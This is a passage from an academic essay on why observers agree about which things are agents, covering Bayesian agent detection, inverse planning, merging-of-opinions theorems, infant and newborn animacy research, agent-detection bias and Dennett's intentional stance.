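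The evidence from the random path is weak, so observers with different priors can still disagree after seeing it. Guessing each move at random from the four options would score 138.6, slightly better than either family. The likelihoods favour a device by only about 12 to 1, so an observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for "agent" ends at 0.08, while one who starts at 0.99 ends at 0.89.

The verdict on the fifth path depends on whether the observer thinks agents can switch goals. The figure of 30.3 comes from a version of the model in which they can. If they can't, the agents' figure rises to 92.1 and the verdict changes to "device". Two observers could watch every step of this path, reason perfectly and reach opposite conclusions with great confidence, because they had different ideas of what an agent is like.

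The number of goals matters too. In the wall example, ten moves to the right settled nothing, yet here a straight path counts in favour of an agent. To see why, suppose the triangle makes ten moves to the right across empty squares, with a balloon further along the row. It has faced the same situation n = 10 times and always responded in the same way. The device formula gives this a probability of

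6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)] = 6/1716 = 1/286

For the agent whose goal is that balloon, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), or 1/11. This goal has a weight of 1/4, so the agents as a family score at least 1/44, more than 6 times the devices' score. They score higher because the observer has spread belief over a great many devices but only four goals. With 26 equally likely goals, of which only this one fits, the two families would tie, and with 100 the devices would score higher. The observer cannot tell from the triangle's behaviour how many goals to consider.

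Orseau and colleagues wanted a definition of agency that depends little on human habits of thought, and they left the comparison with human judgments for later. Their results show that shared evidence could bring observers to the same verdict, but psychologists would have to test whether people reason this way.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

The best-known psychological work is on the narrower problem of telling which goal an agent has. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people solve it by running planning in reverse. Someone who is planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts from what was done and asks which goal would have made it sensible:

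P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Baker and colleagues calculate the first term on the right by assuming that an agent incurs a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, and usually chooses the options with a lower total penalty. One parameter sets how reliably it does so.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a solid wall, viewers thought A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. So the viewers, like the observers in the wall example, considered what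 the dot could have done as well as what it did.

Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with four models. In three of them the observer plans in reverse, but each makes a different assumption about goals: the agent has one fixed goal, its goal can change, or it may have a subgoal on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards. A second group of 16 people judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. A third group of 23 watched up to four trips and predicted which route the same dot would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers.

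| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The fit is very good, but the rule of thumb does nearly as well on the first task. The difference comes from a few clips in which the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. If the dot had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb doesn't use the earlier moves, so it rates the two about the same. Most of the time, though, a person could make these judgements without reverse planning.

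Another slight weakness is that no single model does best on every task. The model with changing goals is best on the first two tasks and poor on the third, where the model with subgoals is best. People seem to bring different assumptions about goals to different tasks, and the models do not explain how people choose those assumptions. The correlations are also with average ratings, so they provide little information about how far any two viewers agreed.

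For the puzzle about agents, the main limitation is that the researchers told everyone the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, so nobody had to decide whether they were watching an agent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch a model with two levels. At the upper level, an observer would choose between intentional, animate and inanimate explanations of a movement. At the lower level, the observer would look for the best explanation of the chosen kind. Orseau and colleagues later carried out a similar comparison, but they did not test people.

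Later research has mostly applied the approach to new kinds of goals and younger observers. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends reverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering someone who is trying to climb a hill. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), five-year-olds already attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least effort, but the origin of this ability was still an open question. If the assumption turns out to be innate, some of the agreement that seems to come from shared evidence comes from this shared assumption instead.

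### Merging of opinions

In the wall example, a shared stream of evidence overcame a very large difference in priors. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 shows that this happens under quite general conditions. Two observers watch the same endless sequence of events, x₁, x₂ and so on. Let P and Q be the probabilities that each assigns to the possible sequences. After n observations, the distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event A:

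dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

("sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the values if there is no largest one.)

According to the theorem, if every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, then Q gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, both observers expect dₙ to shrink to zero. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) summarises the condition as agreement about which events are possible.

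QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the example of two people watching the same coin. One begins by expecting heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, there were 386 heads in the first 600 flips, and by then the two people put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 0.635 and 0.647. The distance dₙ had fallen more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because it covers every event in the endless future, including the exact long-run share of heads. (Strictly, a related theorem guarantees merging when the coin has one fixed bias.)

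The condition is more demanding than it sounds. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that two observers who give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 can satisfy it, while two who give it 0 and 0.000001 do not. They argue that rationality does not require people to meet the condition, and that it assumes a lot of initial agreement. They also warn that each observer's certainty that their opinions will merge is a fact about the observers' probabilities, and does not guarantee that the opinions will merge.

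The theorem also covers only the long run. Over any finite stretch, evidence can drive two careful reasoners further apart. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens when one observer thinks the evidence is more likely if a claim is true and the other thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. Suppose two walkers see a brown shape on a windy path, and it goes still as they approach. Both think a dead leaf would do this with probability 0.6. The first thinks an animal would probably run away, and would go still with probability only 0.2. The second knows that young hares freeze, and puts the probability that an animal would go still at 0.9. If the first walker started with a probability of 0.4 that the shape was an animal, and the second with 0.6, they end with 0.18 and 0.69. The observers in the wall example avoided this because they agreed beforehand about how an agent would move.

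Blackwell and Dubins's observers see the same sequence, whereas two people who agree about dogs have mostly watched different dogs. This difference probably matters little, because dogs are similar enough that people who watch different ones should end up with similar forecasts, just as people who flip different coins from the same mint should. The explanation therefore already relies on some regularity in how dogs behave.

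The deeper difficulty is that the theorem concerns predictions of what observers will see, while "agent" is a label for how they explain it. Suppose one observer thinks the object on the grid is trying to reach its target. Another thinks it contains a table listing a move for every position and every arrangement of walls, and that these moves happen to lead to the target. If both expect the same rate of slips, they give the same probability to every possible path, so dₙ is zero before the object moves. Their forecasts would never differ, however long they watched, but one would still call it an agent and the other a device. Sharing a concept as well as forecasts requires further conditions, such as those for natural latents, which are hidden quantities that each of several separate observations reveals.

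### A planner inside the device

The obvious way to settle this dispute is to prefer the simpler description. A table of moves for every arrangement of walls would be enormous, while "it is trying to reach that square" is short. The most general version of this idea, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives a hypothesis a prior of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Orseau and colleagues consider using this prior for both families and find a problem with it.

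The device does not need a table. It can contain a planner, meaning a program that takes a goal and calculates the best moves. Suppose that the planner is c bits long. For any goal that takes ℓ bits to describe, there is then a device of about ℓ + c bits that behaves exactly like an agent with that goal, because it consists of the planner with the goal written into it. Its prior is 2^−c times the prior for the goal. Adding up over all goals gives M_d ≥ 2^−c · M_g, and therefore:

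M_g / M_d ≤ 2^c

The evidence can never favour "agent" by more than this limit, however long the observer watches. In the wall example, each detour multiplied the odds by 27, adding about 4.75 bits of evidence. If the planner were 1,000 bits long, the evidence could reach the limit after about 210 detours.

A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is still more than enough to convince anyone, but it comes entirely from how the observer counts bits. The observer counts the planner's bits when describing the system as a device, but not when describing it as an agent, because planning is part of what "agent" means in this formalism. If the observer counted them in both cases, the two descriptions would be practically the same program, and it would make little difference which one the observer preferred.

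One response is to penalise a program for its running time as well as its length. Planning is slow, so a device with a planner inside it is penalised heavily, and the agent description regains an advantage. But Orseau and colleagues note that if every step of computation counts against devices while planning doesn't count against agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by reducing the prior for each goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, which seems rather arbitrary.

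They also mention, in a single sentence, a prior that depends on the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge. This is probably the right answer for human observers. Nobody can predict a dog from its neurons, so describing it as an agent takes less computation for all of us. An observer with unlimited computing power, like Dennett's Martians, would not have that reason to prefer the agent description. So people's agreement would depend on similar limits as well as similar evidence.

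### Behaviour and simplicity do not fix preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a related result about what agents want. They consider an observer, such as an AI system meant to serve human wishes, that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. They ask whether the observer can split the person's policy, π, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, well or badly. A split is acceptable if applying p to R reproduces the policy, p(R) = π.

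Far too many splits into a planner and a reward function fit the observed behaviour, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into that behaviour. Once the observer admits that people may be irrational, observation alone therefore rules out no reward function. This goes further than the point that a reward of zero fits everything.

One would hope that simplicity could remove the silly splits, but three of them are about as simple as any split can be:

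- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they are doing, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs little more than a description of π itself, and any split must contain enough information to reproduce π. A sensible account of a person probably needs more, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the observer found the sensible split (p, R), the opposite split (−p, −R) would be about equally complex, since turning one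 into the other takes only a couple of minus signs. In the opposite split, the person wants the reverse of everything and is systematically bad at getting it.

The mathematics depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible split is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible splits are more complex than silly ones, but they present this as a conjecture. The opposite split exists whether or not the conjecture is true, and its existence is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish someone who loves chocolate from someone who hates it and keeps eating it by mistake.

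Yet people do make this distinction, often in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions because they include ideas about what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. People share these assumptions only partly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational.

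That result is about what agents want, but the same difficulty affects the test for whether something is an agent. The triangle that turned at every wall counted as a device only because the list of possible goals contained four balloons and nothing else. If the observer had allowed turning at walls as a goal, the triangle would have counted as an agent pursuing it perfectly. Two people can agree that the triangle has no goal only if they already agree that turning at walls is not something anyone would want.

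## Explaining agreement by shared evolved cognition

Perhaps people share assumptions about agents because they inherited them. If natural selection gave everyone mental mechanisms that respond to the same cues, people can agree without weighing much evidence or consulting each other.

Optical illusions show how shared cognition could produce agreement. Almost everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead. Its image in the eye is about the same size in both positions, so people probably share the illusion because their visual systems work alike. Scholl and Tremoulet (2000) argue in *Perceptual causality and animacy* that the visual system infers that things are alive, or that one thing made another move, much as it infers three-dimensional shape. If so, people should also share mistakes about which things are agents.

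### A dot that swerves

Heider and Simmel's film of fighting triangles contains too many cues to show which ones matter. In 2000, the psychologists Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman removed nearly all of them. They showed people one small shape crossing an otherwise empty screen and asked them to rate how alive it looked. Partway across, the shape changed speed and direction at the same moment. Viewers rated it as more alive when its speed changed more and when it turned more sharply. A rectangle also looked more alive if its long axis pointed in the direction it was moving.

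Tremoulet and Feldman suggested that people see a thing as alive when its path would be unlikely for an inanimate object in that setting. A billiard ball doesn't speed up and swerve in the middle of the table, for example, but it does turn at a cushion. So the same swerve should make an object look less alive when something nearby could have caused the turn.

*Motion context and animacy* reports a test of this. The researchers reproduced the single-dot result, then added a stationary rectangle to the screen. When the dot turned just as it reached the rectangle, viewers tended not to see the turn as intentional. It made no difference whether the dot then followed the path physics predicts for a bounce. So people seem to check for a possible outside cause without working out whether it would have produced the movement.

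Looking alive is not quite the same as looking like an agent, but Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that the more alive a dot looked, the more intentional its movement looked. They also found that a single stationary dot could strengthen or weaken the impression, depending on its position relative to the moving dot's path.

### Wolves and sheep

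A viewer who sees a swerving dot as just a dot might still rate it as alive because they guess that the experimenter hopes to hear this. In 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl avoided this problem with tasks that people could do well only if they could see a chase. In one, viewers watched a crowd of moving shapes and reported whether one of them, the "wolf", was pursuing another, the "sheep". In another, viewers steered the sheep and tried to escape a wolf hidden in the crowd.

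Gao and colleagues varied the angle, θ, by which the wolf could stray from the direct line to the sheep. Viewers were good at spotting a wolf that headed almost straight for the sheep, and worse when it strayed further. The direction the shapes faced also affected how well viewers spotted the wolf. Varrier, Su and colleagues later used the same angle to define how direct a chase is.

A wolf that strays can still be an effective hunter. If it moves at speed v, and every direction within θ of the direct line is equally likely, its average speed towards the sheep is

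v · sin θ / θ

with θ in radians. At 30 degrees this is 95% of v, at 60 degrees 83%, and at 90 degrees still 64%. Gao and colleagues call such pursuit "stalking" when it is real but hard to see. An ideal Bayesian observer who watched for long enough would detect it. People often miss it, which suggests that they rely on a few cues, such as heading straight for something, and do not use all the evidence on the screen.

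They also have to look for the chase. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* describes an experiment in which each object added to a display lengthened people's search for a chase by twice as much as it lengthened their search for objects of the same colour. A chase does not immediately stand out among other objects, so two people who both have the relevant mechanism could still disagree because only one of them was watching the right pair of shapes.

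### Things that answer back

Unlike a stone, which moves when something hits it, a mouse can react to a cat from a distance. To test whether infants use this kind of reaction as a cue to agency, experimenters introduced 12-month-olds to an unfamiliar furry object, which later turned to one side. When the object had no face, infants tended to look the same way if it had beeped and flashed in response to what they did, but not if its beeps and flashes had been unrelated to their behaviour. They also tended to look the same way if the object had a face, even when it had not responded to them. The timing of the beeps and flashes was therefore enough to make infants treat a faceless object as something that could look at things.

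Beier and Carey (2013) studied how infants interpret an object that responds to somebody else. They concluded that infants take the context into account in this case, whereas earlier work suggested that timing alone is enough when the object responds to the infant directly. They think two different mechanisms are involved. If they are right, there is no single inherited detector of agents, and people might be more alike in some of the mechanisms than in others.

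### What infants expect of a hand and a box

Adults have had years to learn how animals and people move, so infants provide a better test of what is inherited. Most infant studies measure looking time. In a habituation study, the experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then shows two changed versions of it. If infants look longer at one version, the researchers infer that it departs further from what the infants expected.

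In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method to study reaching. Infants watched a person reach for one of two toys, say a bear on the left, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the person reached either to the right for the bear or to the left for the other toy. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer at the reach to the left, even though it was the more familiar movement, which suggests that they understood the original reach as aimed at the bear. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when they saw a rod about the size of an arm touch the toy.

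Infants could learn about goals from people and gradually extend the idea to other things, or they could have a specialised system that responds to anything with the right features, such as self-propelled motion. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) tested these views on 5-month-olds, then the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people. If the first view is right, 5-month-olds should not yet attribute goals to a box.

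The infants saw a box that appeared to move by itself go up to one of two objects. The experimenters then swapped the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the box went to the other object than when it went to the original object in its new place. They did not show this difference if only one object had been present at the start, presumably because a box that approaches the only object available has not shown a preference for it.

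This is good evidence that infants don't slowly extend the ability from people to boxes, but it doesn't rule out a role for learning. By five months, infants have spent much of their waking lives watching people, and they may generalise quickly.

Woo and colleagues (2023) found signs of such learning in 3-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves (*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence of first-person experience with reaching actions*). These infants did not initially expect a reach to be for an object rather than a place. But they treated an object as the goal after seeing someone reach for it wherever it was, and a place as the goal after seeing someone reach there whatever it held. They drew no such conclusions from passive movements. Infants may therefore start out assuming that a reach has some goal, and need evidence to find out which.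 If so, part of what people inherit is a way of using shared evidence.

### Efficient movement

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) asked whether infants expect agents to move efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. A control group saw the same jump with the barrier out of the way, so the jump was unnecessary. Both groups then saw scenes with no barrier, in which the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the larger circle.

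Once the barrier was gone, infants who had seen the object jump over it looked longer at the jump than at a straight path, although they had already watched the jump many times and the straight path was new. With nothing in the way, the straight path was the sensible one. The control group showed no such preference. Both groups had seen the same jump, so the difference must have come from whether the barrier had made the jump necessary.

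This is an infant's version of the wall example in the previous section. That example worked only because both observers already assumed that an agent would usually make the best available move towards its target. The experiment with the circles suggests that people make this assumption by their first birthday. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review research on how infants reason about agents and credit Gergely and Csibra with first demonstrating this.

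It is less clear whether infants think the circle wants anything. By 1998 Gergely's group had moved away from the intentional stance, and *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the change with the chicken that crossed the road. We can say that the chicken wanted to be on the other side, or just that it crossed to get there. According to the paper, infants begin with the simpler explanation, which connects the action, the goal and the surroundings without mentioning a mind. This is slightly less than seeing an agent, because an infant who considers only the barrier itself need not think about what the circle knows.

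Self-propelled motion also plays a limited role in whether infants see a goal. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, found that infants attribute goals more readily to things that move by themselves, but can do so without direct evidence of what started the movement. In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, 48 infants saw a circle approach a toy after it either started moving by itself or was pushed by a rod. Infants in both groups responded as if the circle had a goal. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration, not motion onset* reviews such findings and concludes that simple self-started motion is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to see a goal.

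Self-started motion affects how infants expect an object to behave physically. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young infants' reasoning about physical events involving inert and self-propelled objects*, showed a box to infants aged 5 to 6.5 months. If the box had moved only when a hand pushed it, the infants were surprised when it reversed direction on its own or stayed still after something hit it. If it had moved by itself, neither event surprised them. They may have concluded only that the box had its own source of power, as a wind-up toy does. Two people could share that conclusion and still disagree about whether the toy is an agent.

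### The first days of life

Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2016), in *Visual cues of motion that trigger animacy perception at birth*, tested newborns, who have had very little time to learn. The newborns preferred to look at an object that started to move by itself over one that did not. The researchers then removed that cue and used two displays that differed only in whether the object touched something as it changed direction. The newborns had no preference, although a further experiment showed that they could tell these two displays apart.

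A follow-up study, *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and Simion, 2021), tested changes of speed. A single change did not attract newborns' attention. They preferred an object that abruptly sped up and then slowed down, but not one that slowed down and then sped up. Newborns therefore seem to respond to some of the cues that affect adults but not others. The adults in Tremoulet and Feldman's study needed only one change, though it combined speed with direction.

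The researchers describe these preferences as biases in attention, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim. A newborn who looks at one moving shape for longer than another has not necessarily classified either as an agent. But a small bias could have large effects, because a child who looks more at things that start moving by themselves will see more of people and animals, and learn more about them. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, attributes these early preferences to a rudimentary system below the cortex, which develops further over the next few years. If that is correct, people start with the same bias, and years of similar experience explain much of the rest of their agreement.

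Even newborns a few days old have seen things move, but researchers can control an animal's early experience much more strictly. *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy* (Lorenzi and Vallortigara, 2021) compares the cues that affect several species.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

The best-known claim about infants and moving shapes, that infants prefer a helper to a hinderer, recently failed a large test. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes repeatedly failing to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

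ManyBabies 4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories, repeated the experiment and included 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in its analysis. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that about 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. (These are the figures as first published, and the journal issued a correction in 2025.)

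This result is evidence against the claim that infants of this age prefer helpers, at least in this display. It is not evidence that they fail to see the climber as an agent, because an infant could see that the climber is trying to get up the hill, and that one character is helping, without liking the helper more. But it does remove some indirect support that the original finding had given to the view that infants understand the climber's goal. Infants who didn't understand the goal would have had little reason to favour the helper.

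*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) shows that infants can expect agents to move efficiently without understanding helping. In one experiment, 12-month-olds gave no sign of understanding that a helper's purpose is to make things easier for someone else. To check whether infants could understand the animation at all, the researchers tested another 24 with almost the same animation, in which the character receiving help either went straight to its goal or took a needless detour. The infants looked longer at the detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were 324 times as probable if infants expect efficient movement as if they do not.

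The infants looked at the detour for 17.3 seconds on average, but their looking times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.5 seconds. As with the survey averages discussed earlier, a difference between group averages doesn't show how many individuals share the expectation. ManyBabies 4 is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about other striking results from small groups of infants. Woodward's finding is safer than most because many laboratories have repeated it.

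### Observers with different brains

If people agree because their brains share certain mechanisms, someone who lacks one of them should disagree with everyone else. Heberlein and Adolphs (2004), in *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge*, studied a patient with damage to both amygdalae, groups of nuclei in the temporal lobes that help process emotional and social information. The patient watched a film of moving shapes that most people describe as a social drama, and described it in purely geometric terms.

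The patient's vision was otherwise normal, and the patient could describe social scenes in control tasks. Eight people with damage to a different area, the orbitofrontal cortex, did not have the same difficulty. These results fit the idea that the amygdala contributes to seeing agents in shapes. However, one of the 34 women in Heider and Simmel's first group, whose brain was presumably healthy, also gave a mostly geometrical description. If 3% of people without brain damage do this, a single patient is weak evidence.

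A later paper, *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala* (2019), reports on three people with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala. They attributed human qualities to living things about as much as other people did, but less to inanimate things. This suggests that the amygdala affects only some judgements. People with this damage may disagree with others about laptops and triangles, but they probably agree about dogs. Either other mechanisms are enough for judging dogs, or people learn about dogs in other ways.

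Much more evidence comes from autistic observers. In 2000, the psychologist Ami Klin asked 60 adolescents and adults to describe Heider and Simmel's film. Twenty had a diagnosis of autism, 20 had Asperger syndrome (then a separate diagnosis) and 20 had neither. All had IQs in the normal range. The two autistic groups mentioned only about a quarter of the film's social elements, and about a third of the social descriptions they gave were irrelevant to the plot. Their verbal ability did not account for this.

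In the same year, Frances Abell, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith showed children animations in which, for example, one triangle tricks another. Autistic children often attributed mental states to the triangles, but frequently ones that did not fit the researchers' understanding of the animation. A child who says that a triangle is sad, when the researchers meant it to be deceitful, still agrees with them in treating it as an agent.

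The marking scheme may also exaggerate the difference, because the people who made the films were mostly not autistic. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make animations by moving triangles. Non-autistic viewers were better at recognising what the triangles were meant to be doing when a non-autistic person had moved them. So non-autistic people can have difficulty reading the triangles too, and this seems to depend on how similar the viewer is to the person who moved them. This fits the idea that agreement comes from shared cognition, but the agreement is about what agents are thinking. These studies contain little evidence that autistic and non-autistic people disagree about which things are agents.

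### Mistaking boulders for bears

Some researchers think that evolution gave people cues for recognizing agents and also made them too ready to see agents. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in his 1993 book *Faces in the Clouds* that this is the safer way to err, because a hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear wastes a little effort, but one who mistakes a bear for a boulder may die. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed a mental mechanism that is oversensitive to signs of agents, and he and Guthrie both used the idea to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

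Suppose someone hears a rustle, and p is the probability that an agent made it. Missing an agent costs 1,000, and a false alarm costs 1. For simplicity, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

cost of assuming an agent = (1 − p) × 1

cost of assuming no agent = p × 1,000

Assuming an agent gives the lower expected loss when 1 − p < 1,000p, or p > 1/1,001. At that threshold, someone who always runs will flee about 1,000 harmless rustles for every real agent. More generally, if a person loses M by missing an agent and F by reacting to a false alarm, the threshold is F / (M + F).

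The threshold applies to the probability after hearing the rustle, so evidence still matters. Suppose only one rustle in 10,000 comes from a predator, so the odds of a predator are 1 to 9,999 before the listener considers what the rustle sounded like. The last column shows how many times more likely a predator must be than the wind to make that sound before running is worthwhile.

| Cost of missing an agent | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold for p | Likelihood ratio needed |
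|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,001 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1/101 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1/11 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 9,999 |

People therefore run on weaker evidence when false alarms do little harm, but that doesn't make it sensible to run from every rustle. For an animal that loses a meal each time it runs, the loss from a false alarm could easily be more than 1.

The calculation also concerns what to do, not directly what to see or believe. Someone can buy fire insurance without believing the house will burn down, and can run from a rustle while thinking it is probably the wind. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this general objection to such arguments in 2010. A defender can reply that an animal with half a second to react has no time to compare the risks, so evolution may have built the bias into perception. Barrett also allows that people usually correct a false alarm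 when they look again. This defence is plausible, but it requires a further claim about how brains save time, which does not follow from the calculation.

The experimental evidence for the bias is fairly weak. If people see agents too readily because agents can be dangerous, one might expect frightened people to see more of them. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in experiments published in 2019, using tasks such as detecting a human figure in moving dots and judging whether geometrical shapes were acting intentionally. Threatening the participants barely increased the number of agents they detected, if at all. Defenders can say that laboratory threats are too mild, or that evolution fixed the threshold for detecting agents, so it doesn't vary with fear. The second reply makes the proposal much harder to test.

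Expectation seems to matter more. In another 2019 study, Marc Andersen and colleagues asked people to look for beings in a virtual forest. Those who expected a high probability of meeting one reported many more that were not there. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but by much less. The cost calculation can accommodate this finding, because a higher expectation raises p. But the finding counts against a mechanism that fires at every rustle regardless of context, and it suggests that belief in spirits may cause people to detect them, as well as the other way round.

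In the conference poster *Chasing the supernatural*, Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) report that how people perceive chasing is related to their spiritual experiences. The correlation is compatible with either one causing the other.

Gao and colleagues' findings also pose a problem for the proposal. Their viewers overlooked a wolf that closed in on its prey at 83% of its top speed. A mechanism that tolerates many false alarms to avoid missing a predator should have detected it. But the viewers were in no danger, so this counts only against versions of the proposal in which the mechanism is oversensitive in every situation.

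Even if people do have a bias towards seeing agents, it explains only some of their agreement. It could explain why they share false alarms about clouds and creaking floors, but not why they agree that stones are not agents, since the bias makes that judgement less likely.

### Why these cues?

Shared errors are the best evidence for inherited mechanisms. Nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers saw cardboard triangles as living beings, although the triangles had no goals. Evidence about the triangles cannot easily explain this agreement. Local customs cannot easily explain it either, because Shuar and German viewers made similar mistakes about moving dots.

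But those viewers would presumably also have agreed, if asked, that cardboard shapes don't really fight, just as people agree that the moon looks larger near the horizon but isn't. Inherited cues explain how the triangles look, but to judge that they aren't really fighting, viewers have to know what a film is. People must also rely on more than motion to judge a chess program, because it can play well while nothing moves except text on a screen. If inherited cues were the main source of agreement, people should agree less about things that lack them.

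The explanation also leaves open why humans have these cues and not others. If evolution had made people see everything blue as an agent, they would agree just as well. Some of the cues may be by-products. Any visual system might respond strongly to sudden changes, and newborns' preferences could reflect little more than that. The infants' expectations about the barrier are harder to explain this way, because the jump was the same movement with or without the barrier.

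More likely, people evolved to use these cues because they were useful. Most things our ancestors met that started moving unaided and went round obstacles were animals, and expecting an animal to head for its goal was a good way to predict where it would go next. If so, people share these cues because they inherited them, but the cues evolved in the first place because of how animals behave.

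## Explaining agreement by patterns in behaviour

The behaviour that made inherited cues useful may also explain the agreement more directly. On this view, people agree that a dog is an agent and a stone is not because attributing goals to a dog lets them describe much of what it does in very few words, while attributing goals to a stone adds nothing useful.

An obvious objection is that a short description matters only to someone who can't use the long one. Dennett answers with a story about Martians.

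### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining beings from Mars to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of moving particles, and can work out days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close without supposing that anybody wants anything. It seems to follow that people are agents only to observers with limited intellects.

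Dennett replies that these Martians would still fail to see which differences matter. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. The market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently, or if another broker had placed the order. Dennett compares a Martian who doesn't realise this to someone who has examined one spark plug but doesn't know that other devices would fit the socket and do the same job.

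He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her replies make it clear that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling knew nothing about the junction, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

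Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. The Martian must already think the Earthling has beliefs, because nobody competes with a thing they take to be a mere mass of particles. A member of his audience in Oxford also objected that the Martian could calculate the Earthling's prediction, as a series of physical signals, and so would not be surprised by it. Dennett agrees, but says the Martian would still be baffled that a machine with so little information had produced a true sentence.

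The Martians therefore miss what many possible events have in common, though they miss no single event. In the earlier wall example, a Martian could calculate the object's path separately for every arrangement of walls without noticing that one goal explains all the paths. This seems the best argument that the pattern belongs to the object and isn't just a product of our ignorance, because how the object would respond to different walls doesn't depend on who is watching. But the Martians might still have no use for the pattern.

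### Patterns as short descriptions

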